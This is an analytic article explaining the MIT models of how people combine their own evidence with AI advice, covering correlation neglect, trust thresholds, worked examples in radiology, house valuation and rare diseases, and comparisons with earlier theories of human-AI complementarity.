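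Amin and colleagues' version is less restrictive because it divides the pool into cues that the AI can access and cues that it cannot, such as some physical observations. Overlap depends on how many of the accessible cues the person has. Suppose the AI can access 10 cues from the film and the patient's records. The radiologist has 8 of them, plus 2 from examining the patient. An AI with 5 of the accessible cues shares 4 with her on average, and one with all 10 shares 8. The second AI is twice as capable, but the expected overlap is 0.8 in both cases.

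With so few cues, a particular AI's overlap with the radiologist can differ considerably from the average. An AI that draws 5 of the 10 accessible cues has a 56% chance of sharing exactly 4 with the radiologist, a 22% chance of sharing 3 and a 22% chance of sharing all 5. These differences shrink as the number of cues grows, and Amin and colleagues prove their result in the limit of a very large pool of cues.

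If the assumptions hold, overlap is a property of the person and the type of task, and capability is a property of the AI. Amin and colleagues can then ask what happens when a better AI replaces a worse one while overlap stays the same. They argue that treating overlap as fixed is reasonable for successive generations of a language model, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, as long as their information sources remain fairly stable. They say overlap can change if the AI gains access to a new kind of data, for example from a new sensor, or if people change how they work and pay attention to different evidence.

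The assumption of random drawing is harder to defend. Developers do not collect training data at random, and an AI probably learns widely published knowledge, which people in the field also have, before rarer knowledge. Overlap would then fall as the AI improved. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates for two chatbots fit this pattern, with less overlap for the more capable one, but two systems are weak evidence for a general trend.

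Overlap can also rise if an AI improves mainly by getting better at using evidence that its users already have. Suppose the AI in the example gets three more cues, all of which the radiologist already has. It now shares 7 of its 8 cues with her, so the overlap rises to 0.875. Its own accuracy rises by 4.5 percentage points, from 69.1% to 73.6%, which would look like substantial progress on a benchmark. But even a Bayes-rational radiologist would gain only 0.03 points from replacing the old version with the new one.

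## When does the model say AI advice helps or hurts?

For a yes-or-no question with even starting odds, whether AI advice helps depends on two thresholds in the AI's capability. Below the lower threshold, the advice makes the person less accurate than she would be alone (impairment). Between the two, the person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone (complementarity). Above the upper threshold, the AI alone is more accurate than the person with its advice (automation). Kong and colleagues derive both thresholds in Theorem 3.2 for a person who ignores the overlap completely (α = 0). If the overlap is low enough, the lower threshold disappears and the advice never makes the person less accurate.

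### Deriving the two thresholds

When α is 0, the person's combined log-odds are ℓ_H + βℓ_A, and her accuracy is Φ(r), where r is the signal-to-noise ratio of those log-odds. Accuracy increases with r, so the most accurate of the three has the largest r².

| | r² |
|---|---|
| Person alone | τ_H / 2 |
| AI alone | τ_A / 2 |
| Team | (τ_H + βτ_A)² / [2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)] |

Advice helps if the team's r² is larger than the person's. Multiplying both sides by the team's denominator gives:

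(τ_H + βτ_A)² > τ_H × (τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)

After expansion, τ_H² cancels and every remaining term contains βτ_A. Dividing by βτ_A leaves βτ_A > (β + 2λ − 2)τ_H, so the lower threshold is:

τ_aug = τ_H(β + 2λ − 2) / β

The subscript stands for augmentation. The threshold is positive only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. For someone who takes the AI's reports at face value (β = 1), advice can therefore do harm only if she already has more than half of the AI's cues.

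An equivalent form of the threshold is τ_aug = τ_H[1 − 2(1 − λ)/β], where 1 − λ is the share of the AI's cues that are new to the person. The threshold is therefore never higher than τ_H, so advice from an AI at least as capable as the person cannot make her less accurate, even if she double-counts every cue they share.

For the upper threshold, the comparison is between the team and the AI alone:

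(τ_H + βτ_A)² > τ_A × (τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)

This time β²τ_A² cancels, which leaves a quadratic in τ_A:

τ_H² + (2β − 1)τ_Hτ_A − 2βλτ_A² > 0

If there is any overlap, the left side is positive for a very weak AI and negative for a very strong one, and it changes sign once. The quadratic formula gives the point where it does:

τ_auto = τ_H[2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

When the AI is as capable as the person, the left side of the quadratic equals 2β(1 − λ)τ_H², which is positive as long as the AI has some new evidence. The upper threshold is therefore above τ_H, and the lower one is below it. This means an equally capable person and AI always do better together than either does alone, however much the person trusts the AI. The team can do worse than the person only if the AI is weaker, and worse than the AI only if the AI is stronger, so it never does worse than both. This guarantee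 depends on even starting odds.

### The map of three regions

Kong and colleagues plot the result with the AI's capability on the horizontal axis and overlap on the vertical axis. When trust is 1, the advice impairs decisions in the top left corner, where the AI is weak and the person already has most of its evidence. The edge of this region is a straight line from an overlap of 0.5, for an AI with almost no capability, to an overlap of 1, for an AI as capable as the person.

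The automation region is on the right. Its edge moves left as overlap rises, because the AI can more easily outperform a person who has little to add. The complementarity region lies between the other two. It is widest at low overlap and shrinks to a point at the top, where the person and the AI have exactly the same evidence and all three accuracies are equal.

The far right of the map is empty because the AI's capability cannot exceed τ_H/λ, the limit at which it has all of the person's cues. Automation always begins somewhat below this limit. For example, at an overlap of 0.5 and a trust of 1, automation begins when the AI is 1.62 times as capable as the person, and the limit is 2 times.

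If there is no overlap, a person with a trust of at least one half always improves on the AI. With less trust, she wastes so much of the AI's evidence that a capable enough AI does better alone. At a trust of one quarter, this happens once the AI is twice as capable as she is.

### A worked example

Suppose the person's capability is 1, so that she is right 76.0% of the time alone. She already has nine-tenths of the AI's evidence (λ = 0.9), ignores this overlap and takes the AI's reports at face value (β = 1). The thresholds are:

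τ_aug = (1 + 1.8 − 2) / 1 = 0.80

τ_auto = (1 + √8.2) / 3.6 = 1.07

The advice hurts if the AI's capability is below 0.80, the level at which the AI alone is 73.6% accurate. The team is the most accurate from 0.80 to 1.07, and the AI alone is the most accurate from 1.07 to the limit of 1.11. The accuracies in the table come from the paper's formulas.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Team, full neglect | Team, Bayes-rational person | Most accurate: person, AI or neglectful team |
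|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% | Person |
| 0.29 | 64.7% | 75.1% | 76.1% | Person |
| 0.50 | 69.1% | 75.3% | 76.1% | Person |
| 0.80 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% | Person and team tie |
| 1.00 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% | Team |
| 1.07 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.9% | Team and AI tie |
| 1.11 | 77.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | AI |

Throughout this example, the AI has so little new evidence that even a Bayes-rational person would gain at most 1.2 points from it.

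Ignoring the overlap does not make decisions worse when the AI is exactly as capable as the person. Both the Bayes-rational person and the person who ignores the overlap then give the two totals equal weight, so they reach the same answer in every case, although the person who ignores the overlap is too confident.

Theorem 3.2 covers only people who neglect the overlap completely. Kong and colleagues say that the same forces operate less strongly when a person allows for part of it. In the example, someone who allowed for half of the overlap (α = 0.5) would still lose accuracy with any AI with a capability below 0.76, so the harmful range would barely shrink. But their largest loss would be about 0.4 points instead of 0.9.

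### Does a more capable AI do more harm?

In the example, Zewe's claim that a more capable AI does more harm is true only until the AI's capability reaches about 0.29, where the team's accuracy is lowest, at 75.1%. From there to 0.80, each improvement in the AI reduces the harm, and above 0.80 the AI does no harm.

The example is typical. Kong and colleagues do not give a formula for the lowest point, but setting the derivative of the team's r² to zero gives:

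AI capability at the lowest point = τ_aug / (β + 2λ)

Impairment occurs only when β + 2λ is greater than 2, so the lowest point always comes less than halfway through the harmful range. With an overlap of 0.9 and a trust of 1, it comes 36% of the way through. The loss formula that Amin and colleagues derived for numerical estimates peaks at the same fraction of its harmful range.

The paper is more careful than the release, saying that a more capable AI *can* make the team less accurate. This is correct, since replacing an AI with a capability of 0.10 by one with 0.29 lowers the team's accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%. The headline of Nour ITS's (2026) article for the trade site Inside Telecom, *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, also kept the "can".

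The harm shrinks again because it comes from giving cues unequal weights. Suppose a person has nine equally informative cues, and an AI repeats some of them but adds no new ones. She ignores the overlap and has a trust of 1, so she gives each repeated cue a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 1. The table shows how many properly weighted cues would give her the same accuracy.

| Cues the AI repeats | Equivalent number of properly weighted cues |
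|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8.33 |
| 9 | 9 |

If the AI repeats all nine cues, every weight doubles. Her total also doubles but keeps the same sign, so she gives the same answer. She does worst when the AI repeats three of the nine, because those three then outweigh the other six too often.

In the model, the most capable AI improves the accuracy of someone who doesn't realise it is telling her what she already knows, unless she already knows everything the AI knows. With an overlap of 0.9, it raises her accuracy from 76.0% to 76.9%, even though she doesn't account for the overlap at all. Zewe's article also opens by claiming that even the most capable AI won't improve such a person's accuracy, without limiting the claim to complete overlap.

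### How large can the harm be?

Kong and colleagues show where advice does harm but do not say how much harm is possible. Their formulas imply a limit. Let x be the AI's capability divided by the person's. The team's r² relative to the person's is then:

(1 + βx)² / (1 + β(β + 2λ)x)

More overlap makes the denominator larger, so the worst case is complete overlap (λ = 1). Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero shows that the most harmful AI has x = 1/(β + 2). At that value the numerator is 4(β + 1)²/(β + 2)² and the denominator is β + 1, which gives:

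worst r² relative to the person alone = 4(β + 1) / (β + 2)²

When trust is 1, the result is 8/9, the same as in the example with nine cues. At worst, then, double-counting has the same effect as losing a ninth of her evidence. How much her accuracy falls depends on how accurate she was to begin with. The drop is largest for someone who is right about 85% of the time, whose accuracy falls from 84.8% to 83.4%.

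| Trust (β) | Worst r² relative to the person alone | Largest possible loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 0.49 | 8.5 points |

A loss of 1.4 percentage points would still matter in a large hospital, where it would mean 1,400 extra mistakes in every 100,000 X-rays. But this is the worst case unless the person overtrusts the AI, and it requires an AI that has a third of the person's evidence and no evidence the person lacks.

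When trust is 1, a similar limit applies to all the evidence that the person and the AI hold between them. Each shared cue gets a weight of 2 and every other cue a weight of 1, so the person again loses at most a ninth of the evidence. Her accuracy is therefore never more than 1.4 points below what perfect use of every cue would give. It is also never more than 1.4 points below the accuracy of the AI alone, because the AI holds only some of those cues.

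Some real teams fall much further behind the AI, such as people spotting fake hotel reviews (about 4 points) and lay people judging moles (7.5 points). In the model, correlation neglect alone cannot produce gaps that large. Either these people trusted the AI too much or too little, or the experiments did not meet the model's assumptions, for example because participants did not receive calibrated probabilities.

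### How trust moves the thresholds

Both thresholds rise with trust whenever overlap is between 0 and 1 (Corollary 3.3 in the paper). The table gives examples for a person with a capability of 1.

| Trust (β) | Overlap above which harm is possible | Lower threshold at λ = 0.9 | Upper threshold at λ = 0.9 | Upper threshold at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.62 |
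| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.72 |

The lower threshold rises because a more trusting person gives more weight to evidence she has already counted, so the AI must provide more new evidence to make up for the double-counting. The upper threshold rises because a strong AI's advice should get a lot of weight, and a more trusting person comes closer to giving it that much. Undertrust therefore protects her from a weak AI that repeats what she knows, but it also means a less capable AI can outperform the team on its own.

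If her trust is low enough, no AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone. At an overlap of 0.9, a trust of 0.2 or less is low enough. The drawback in this case is small, because the upper threshold falls only from 1.07 to 1.03.

Overtrust can do harm even when the person and the AI share no evidence. If trust is above 2, the lower threshold is positive at every level of overlap, including zero. Suppose a person with a capability of 1 gives an AI three times the weight it deserves. An AI with a capability of 0.2 would lower her accuracy from 76.0% to 75.1%, even if all of its evidence were new to her. Her accuracy would fall because she lets weak evidence outweigh strong evidence, not because she counts any evidence twice.

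Undertrust alone never causes impairment. A person who correctly allows for the overlap but gives the AI too little weight does at least as well as she would without it. But she can do worse than the AI because she doesn't use much of its information.

### The best level of trust

Kong and colleagues point out that the usual target of β = 1 is not the best one when advice is doing harm. They do not give a formula for the best level of trust, but one follows from their decision weights. With even starting odds, a person's answer depends only on the ratio of the weight on the AI's total to the weight on her own. The Bayes-rational person's ratio is τ_H(1 − λ)/(τ_H − λτ_A), and the ratio of someone who ignores the overlap is simply β. The two people give identical answers if:

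β* = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A)

The researchers get the same result in their proof of Proposition 3.4 by differentiating the team's r² with respect to β. No other rule for combining the two totals can be more accurate, so this level of trust recovers all the accuracy lost to correlation neglect.

The best level of trust is below 1 when the AI is weaker than the person and above 1 when it is stronger. When the radiologist has ten cues and the AI has five, four of which she also has, the formula gives 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or 1/3. That level of trust made her as accurate as the Bayes-rational person. She should then change her answer only when the AI disagrees with her and its log-odds are more than three times as far from zero as hers. With a trust of 1, she would change it whenever the AI disagreed and was more confident than she was.

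She can avoid harm without finding the exact value. Rearranging the condition for the lower threshold shows that advice from a weaker AI helps her if her trust is below 2(1 − λ)/(1 − τ_A/τ_H). For the radiologist this limit is 0.8, so any trust between 0 and 0.8 leaves her better off than deciding alone.

The next table gives the best trust for a person with a capability of 1 who ignores the overlap.

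| AI's capability | No overlap | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.82 |

When the AI is stronger, the person should overtrust it because its report already contains most of her own evidence. If she adds her total to the AI's, she counts that evidence twice. Giving the AI's report extra weight reduces the weight of the double-counted evidence relative to the AI's new cues.

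When overlap is high and the AI is about as capable as the person, a small change in the AI's capability changes the best trust a lot. At an overlap of 0.9, the best trust is 0.36 if the AI's capability is 0.8, but 1.82 if it is 1.05. Alone, these AIs are right 73.6% and 76.6% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect without thousands of cases. But the person could use a trust of 1 throughout this range and be at most about 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the Bayes-rational person.

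Kong and colleagues recommend undertrust in the impairment region, but the formula implies that it would help whenever the AI is weaker than the person, because β* is then below 1. In the worked example, this includes AI capabilities between 0.80 and 1, where the team already does better than the person alone.

### Splitting the loss between the two biases

A person who both ignores overlap and distrusts the AI loses accuracy for two reasons. Kong and colleagues separate them by asking how accurate she would be if her trust were 1 and her awareness of the overlap stayed the same:

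neglect cost = accuracy of the Bayes-rational person − her accuracy if β were 1

undertrust cost = her accuracy if β were 1 − her actual accuracy

The two costs add up to her total loss because the middle term cancels. By Proposition 3.4, the neglect cost is never negative. The undertrust cost is also never negative if her trust is at most 1 and the AI is at least as capable as she is.

Suppose a radiologist has 10 cues and an AI has 20, including 6 of hers. Each cue is worth 0.1, as before, so her capability is 1, the AI's is 2, and the overlap is 0.3. She ignores the overlap and gives the AI only a quarter of the trust it deserves. These numbers are invented, but the accuracies follow from the paper's formulas.

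| | α | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | – | 76.0% |
| AI alone | – | – | 84.1% |
| Team as it is | 0 | 0.25 | 81.3% |
| Team with only trust corrected | 0 | 1 | 85.0% |
| Team with only awareness of overlap corrected | 1 | 0.25 | 83.1% |
| Team with both corrected | 1 | 1 | 85.3% |

The total loss is 4.0 points, made up of a neglect cost of 0.3 and an undertrust cost of 3.7. Correcting her trust would also move the team from automation to complementarity, since the team's 85.0% would be higher than the AI's 84.1%.

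The split depends on the order of the corrections. Kong and colleagues correct trust first. If the radiologist instead learned about the overlap first, her accuracy would rise by 1.9 points, and correcting her trust afterwards would add 2.1. Learning about the overlap helps more in this order because she would realise that most of her own evidence is already in the AI's report and give her own total less weight, which partly makes up for her undertrust. The paper's neglect cost of 0.3 points is therefore the gain that remains once trust is right, and it can understate how much someone who still distrusts the AI would gain from learning about the overlap.

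When the AI is weaker than the person, the undertrust cost can be negative, meaning that her distrust helps her. The radiologist who has ten cues and a trust of 1/3 in an AI with five has a neglect cost of 0.56 percentage points and an undertrust cost of −0.56, so her total loss is zero. Correcting only one of her errors would make her less accurate. If her trust rose to 1, her accuracy would fall from 76.3% to 75.8%. If she instead learned about the overlap but still gave the AI a third of its proper weight, it would fall to 76.2%, because she would be discounting the same evidence twice.

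## Does the answer change for estimates, rare conditions and stated confidence?

When both answers start out equally likely, a yes-or-no decision depends only on whether the person's combined log-odds are above or below zero, so exaggerating them does no harm as long as the sign stays the same. Their size matters when she estimates a number, when one answer is much more likely than the other from the start, or when she reports how sure she is. In these cases, a person who ignores overlap can do worse with an AI's advice than either she or the AI would do alone.

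### Estimating a house price

In the February paper, Amin and colleagues study a person who estimates a number and wants to minimize the squared error. In an invented example, an estate agent is valuing a house in a district where prices average $400,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000. Her inspection gives her a reading of the price, whose error also has a standard deviation of $50,000, and an AI's reading is equally accurate. Precision is one divided by the variance, so in units of $50,000 the precisions of her prior knowledge of the district (τ_0), her own reading (τ_H) and the AI's reading (τ_A) are all 1.

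The best estimate from independent sources is their average, weighted by precision. If the agent's reading is $480,000, she averages it with the district's $400,000 and estimates $440,000. If the AI's reading is also $480,000 and she treats it as independent, that figure gets two-thirds of the weight and she estimates $453,300. But if 85% of the AI's evidence came from features she had already inspected (λ = 0.85) and she allowed for this, she would estimate $441,600.

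Amin and colleagues derive the average squared error, or loss, of a person who ignores the overlap:

loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The error in her estimate is a weighted average of three errors. Each has a variance of one over its precision and a weight of its precision over T, so together they contribute 1/T. Her error and the AI's are correlated because they share cues, and this correlation adds the second term.

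1/T is also the loss she expects, because she thinks the three sources are independent. In the example, she expects a loss of 0.333, but her actual loss is 0.522. In money, she thinks her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $28,900, but it is $36,100, which is more than the $35,400 it would be without the AI.

### New information minus misuse

Advice can hurt an estimate even though it contains some new information. Amin and colleagues separate the two effects in their Theorem 1:

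loss alone − loss with advice = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misuse

The value of the new information is the improvement that a Bayes-rational person would get from the advice. To calculate it, the researchers split the AI's reading into a part that the person's own reading predicts and a part that is new to her. The new part has a precision of:

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

In the house example, this is 0.081, so an AI as capable as the agent adds only about 8% to her capability. A Bayes-rational agent's loss would fall by 0.0195, from 0.5 to 0.4805.

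The penalty is the average squared distance between the agent's estimate and the Bayes-rational one. Here it is 0.0417, so the advice raises her loss by 0.0222. Amin and colleagues point out that the two terms can rise together, because people may also make worse use of an AI that offers more new information.

The subtraction works because the Bayes-rational estimate uses all the useful information in the two readings. Its remaining error is uncorrelated with any other estimate the agent could calculate from them, so the squared errors add. The theorem also covers log loss, a score for stated probabilities, but not yes-or-no accuracy, because a probability can be far from the ideal one and still lead to the same answer.

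### Can the team do worse than either member alone?

According to Zewe, a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect "will perform worse than either would on their own". The house example fits, since the agent and the AI would each have a loss of 0.5 alone and the team's loss is 0.522. The table shows what happens with other AIs when the overlap stays at 0.85. Lower figures are better, and the agent's loss alone is always 0.5.

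| AI's capability | AI alone | Team, full neglect | Team, Bayes-rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.528 | 0.498 |
| 0.52 | 0.658 | 0.536 | 0.495 |
| 0.90 | 0.526 | 0.527 | 0.486 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| 1.18 | 0.459 | 0.513 | 0.459 |

The team does worse than either member alone when capability is between about 0.90 and 1.18, the limit at which the AI has all of the agent's cues. Below 0.90, the team does worse than the agent but better than the AI.

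Amin and colleagues show that advice improves an estimate only if the AI's capability is above this threshold:

τ_aug = (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

Advice never hurts if the overlap is below one half, as in the yes-or-no model with a trust of 1. The two thresholds differ only in τ_0. Prior knowledge makes harm more likely because the agent then gives the double-counted evidence too much weight relative to the district average as well as to the agent's other cues.

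If the threshold is above τ_H, an AI exactly as capable as the person makes her worse. The AI alone does as well as she does alone, so the team is worse than both. This happens when the overlap is above:

λ̄ = 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H))

Above this limit, complementarity is impossible, so the best choice is the person alone until the AI becomes more capable than she is, and the AI alone after that. The limit is 0.75 for the estate agent. It would be 0.6 if her prior knowledge were four times as precise as her reading, and 1 if she had no prior knowledge.

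A yes-or-no decision with even starting odds has no such region, because the team is at least as accurate as its weaker member, whatever the person's trust or awareness of overlap. The team's accuracy depends on r, the average of the combined log-odds divided by their standard deviation. The average is w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A. The standard deviation is at most w_H√(2τ_H) + w_A√(2τ_A), reached when the person's errors and the AI's always move together. So r is at least the average divided by this maximum, which is a weighted average of √(τ_H/2) and √(τ_A/2), the values of r for the person alone and the AI alone. A weighted average cannot be lower than the smaller of the two, so the team's r cannot be lower than the weaker member's.

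The release opens with the claim that even the most capable AI won't help someone who doesn't notice the overlap, and this is also true of some estimates. In the table, even the AI with a capability of 1.18 leaves the agent worse off than she would be alone. When τ_0 and τ_H are equal, the loss formula implies that no AI can help her if the overlap is above about 0.81.

The harm to estimates is limited, however. If a person ignores the overlap but trusts the AI correctly, her squared error can rise by at most an eighth. This limit comes from the loss formula with complete overlap. The estate agent's typical error could therefore rise from $35,400 to at most $37,500.

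### Uneven base rates

Most medical conditions are uncommon among the patients tested for them. In an appendix to the November paper, Kong and colleagues extend the yes-or-no model to any base rate, the share of cases where the right answer is yes. In this version, the person starts with the log-odds of the base rate and adds the evidence.

Suppose 20% of patients have a fracture, a radiologist has a capability of 1, and the AI repeats her evidence exactly. The log-odds of a fracture start at −1.39, so she says "fracture" only if her evidence favours it by more than 4 to 1. If she counts her evidence twice, just over 2 to 1 becomes more than 4 to 1, and she says "fracture". She answers as if a third of patients had fractures instead of a fifth. The table applies the appendix's accuracy formula to 1,000 patients.

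| | Fractures found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, or AI alone | 78 | 37 | 84.2% |
| Team, full neglect | 117 | 92 | 82.5% |

The team is less accurate than either member, but it finds 39 more fractures, so a hospital that considers a missed fracture much worse than a false alarm might prefer its results. However, the radiologist could get the same results without the AI by saying "fracture" whenever her evidence favoured it by more than 2 to 1.

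With even odds, the same double-counting would leave her accuracy at 76.0%, because she would need only the sign of the evidence. Here she has to weigh the evidence against the base rate, so its size matters too. Correct log-odds have a variance of twice their average, and Kong and colleagues prove that, for a given r, accuracy is highest when this relation holds. The doubled evidence is too extreme because it has an average of 2 and a variance of 8 instead of 4.

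Uneven base rates can enlarge the regions where the person or the AI alone does best, but never shrink them. Kong and colleagues prove that if a team that ignores overlap does no better than the person alone at a 50% base rate, it does no better at any other base rate. The same holds for the AI alone. Their Theorem F.4 shows that the same three regions exist for base rates close enough to 50%, but complementarity now disappears at some overlap below 1. Above that point, the best choice switches directly from the person to the AI. In the fracture example with an equally capable AI, the team does worse than either member alone when the overlap is above roughly 0.7.

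Undertrust is also a weaker remedy when base rates are uneven. At even odds, the right amount of undertrust made the radiologist with ten cues as accurate as a Bayes-rational one, because only the ratio between her weights on her own evidence and on the AI mattered. But both weights were about 13% too high, so with an uneven base rate she would still give the base rate too little weight. Changing her trust in the AI cannot fix this, because it does not correct the weight on her own evidence.

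### Confidence

Suppose the radiologist is 80% sure of a fracture, starting from even odds, and the AI exactly repeats her evidence. If she counts that evidence twice, her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and she becomes 94% sure. She still answers "fracture", and her accuracy over many patients does not change. But among 100 such patients, 20 have no fracture, although her stated confidence implies only 6.

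Log loss measures this kind of error. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a person gave to the answer that turned out to be right:

| Stated probability | Log loss if right | Log loss if wrong | Average if she is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 94% | 0.06 | 2.83 | 0.62 |

The extra confidence raises her score a little when she is right and lowers it much more when she is wrong. Accuracy does not measure this problem, because a wrong answer counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

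According to Kong and colleagues' formula, a radiologist with a capability of 1 has an average log loss of 0.49 across all patients when she works alone, and so does the AI. If the AI repeats her evidence and she counts it twice, her loss rises to 0.57. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so double-counting removes more than a third of the benefit of her evidence. The team's stated probabilities can therefore be worse than either member's, even when the starting odds are 50–50.

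Whether this matters depends on who uses the probability. If the radiologist makes the final decision, she loses nothing in this example. If a surgeon operates only when the radiologist is at least 90% sure, the AI's repetition would send patients to surgery on evidence below that standard. The radiologist might also cancel a further scan that could have shown the mistake. Kong and colleagues recommend log loss for tasks where other people act on a stated confidence, but their main results and analysis of chatbot users concern accuracy.

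### Two weak signs of a rare disease

Low base rates can also make independent advice unusually valuable. In Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example, a flag from the doctor or the AI alone raised the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raised it to 83.1%. The table shows the results for a million patients, counting a missed case and a needless treatment as one mistake each.

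| Rule | Sick patients treated (of 1,000) | Healthy patients treated (of 999,000) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Treat after one person's or AI's flag | 700 | 9,990 | 10,290 |
| Treat after two independent flags | 490 | 100 | 610 |

By this measure, neither the doctor's judgement nor the AI's has any value alone, because treating nobody leads to fewer mistakes than acting on a single flag. Together they prevent 390 mistakes. Economists call such sources complements because they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and they call sources that repeat each other substitutes.

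Amin and colleagues prove that the value of an AI's advice to a particular person can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards. In one of their constructions, an AI reverses its correct answer whenever a coin lands heads, and only the person sees the coin. The AI's message is useless to anyone else, and the coin alone reveals nothing about the answer, but together they give the answer with certainty. A benchmark that scores the AI by itself would miss all of this value. It could also give a high score to an AI that told an expert nothing new.

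Correlation neglect can also greatly increase mistakes in the rare-disease example. If the AI only repeats the doctor's flag, she will see two flags for each of the 10,690 patients she would have flagged alone. She believes each patient has an 83.1% chance of disease, so she treats them all and makes 10,290 mistakes instead of 1,000.

Even a little repetition can undo the benefit. If the AI copies the doctor's judgement for more than about 4% of patients, chosen at random, and judges the rest independently, treating everyone with two flags leads to more mistakes than treating nobody. Healthy patients are so numerous that a few copied false alarms outnumber the sick patients whom both have flagged. This threshold assumes that a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad. If a missed case were more than about 14 times as bad, the doctor should treat after a single flag anyway, and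 an AI that repeated her judgement would do no harm.

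## How does the model differ from earlier theories?

Before the MIT papers, several researchers had exact theories of when a person and an AI do better together. Most of these theories either let an algorithm combine the two judgements or take the person's way of combining them as given. The MIT model differs mainly in that it derives the person's way of combining them from correlation neglect and trust.

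### Shared errors and shared evidence

The earlier concept closest to overlap is the correlation between a person's judgements and an AI's. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues modelled and measured this correlation for people and AIs that classified images. In their model, the person and the AI each give every possible label a score. The two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation ρ and tend to be higher for the correct label. An algorithm then combines them using Bayesian updating.

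Steyvers and colleagues collected judgements of 4,800 images. In their main results, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and an AI, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two AIs. A person paired with an AI was therefore often more accurate than two people or two AIs, which is how they define complementarity. A hospital can use their theory to work out whether an AI or a second radiologist would add more to the first radiologist's judgement. The MIT model does not cover that choice.

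Kong and colleagues' formulas give the correlation between the person's total evidence and the AI's:

ρ = λ√(τ_A/τ_H)

If the person and the AI are equally capable, overlap and correlation are equal. But the two theories differ on whether more correlation is always bad. In the 2022 theory, more correlation makes the best possible combination less accurate only up to a point. Beyond that point, it makes the combination more accurate, because the algorithm can use the weaker judgement to cancel errors in the stronger one.

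Suppose an AI and a person each score an X-ray for signs of a fracture. Alone, the AI is right 84.1% of the time about whether there is one, and the person 57.9% (both figures are invented). The best combination of their scores is right 84.6% of the time if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, 84.1% if it is 0.2, and 86.8% if it is 0.6. When ρ is 0.6, the person's score contains little information about the fracture but a lot about the AI's errors, perhaps because glare on the film raises both scores. The algorithm corrects for the glare by subtracting part of the person's score from the AI's.

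Correlation cannot help in the MIT model's pool of cues. Putting the formula for ρ into the 2022 condition shows that correlation would start to help only when λτ_A is greater than τ_H, which would require the AI to share more cues with the person than she has. The MIT model therefore covers shared evidence but not a shared source of error such as glare. In the 2022 study, however, an algorithm did all the combining of human and AI judgments, so its theory cannot explain why seeing an AI's advice would make a person less accurate.

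### Fixed weights

In the MIT model, a person gives a weight to her own evidence and a weight to the AI's, and both weights stay the same in every case. The team can still be more accurate than either member. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that this is impossible with a fixed weight. Both results are correct because they describe different ways of using advice.

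Donahue and colleagues divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the patients are split evenly between two types. The figures are average errors in grades.

| Patients | Doctor alone | AI alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
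| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team does best because the doctor relies on the AI mostly where it is better than she is. When the AI has the lower average error, the condition for complementarity is:

(person's average error − AI's average error) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with (AI's error − person's error)

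Here the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the team's improvement over the AI alone. With a fixed weight, the covariance is zero, so the condition fails.

The assumption that the team's error lies between the doctor's and the AI's suits a doctor who chooses between her own answer and the AI's. In the MIT model, she combines her evidence with the AI's, so their errors partly cancel if they are independent. If she and the AI are each right 76.0% of the time and share no evidence, giving both equal weight makes the team right 84.1% of the time.

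In the 2022 theory, the AI can be strong on some patients and weak on others, whereas the MIT model gives it a single capability for the whole task. This matters for fairness. In the table, the doctor's error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when she uses the AI. Donahue and colleagues prove that a team that makes fewer errors than either member cannot also reduce the doctor's error for every type of patient. That conclusion also depends on their assumption, and if doctors do pool evidence, every group could benefit.

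In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people use what they call naive advice weighting. A person who does this averages her own prediction and the algorithm's in the same proportions, whether or not she has information the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm values two houses at $400,000 each. An estate agent thinks the first is worth $340,000 because she has seen that it needs a new roof, and the second $440,000 on a hunch. If she splits the difference both times, she ends up too close to the algorithm's value on the first house and too far from it on the second.

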